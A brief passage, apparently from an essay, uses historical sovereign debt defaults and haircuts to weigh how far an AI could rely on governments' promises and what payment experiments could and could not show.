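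Governments in different centuries have dropped lenders they could replace, and they have found it easier to rewrite promises governed by their own law. There is little reason to think either habit depends on the promise being made to a human. But the average haircut of 37% is almost no help in estimating what an AI should expect to lose.

Experiments with real payments could measure how far AIs believe human promises and what makes them more willing to believe them, but could not show how a government would behave in a war.
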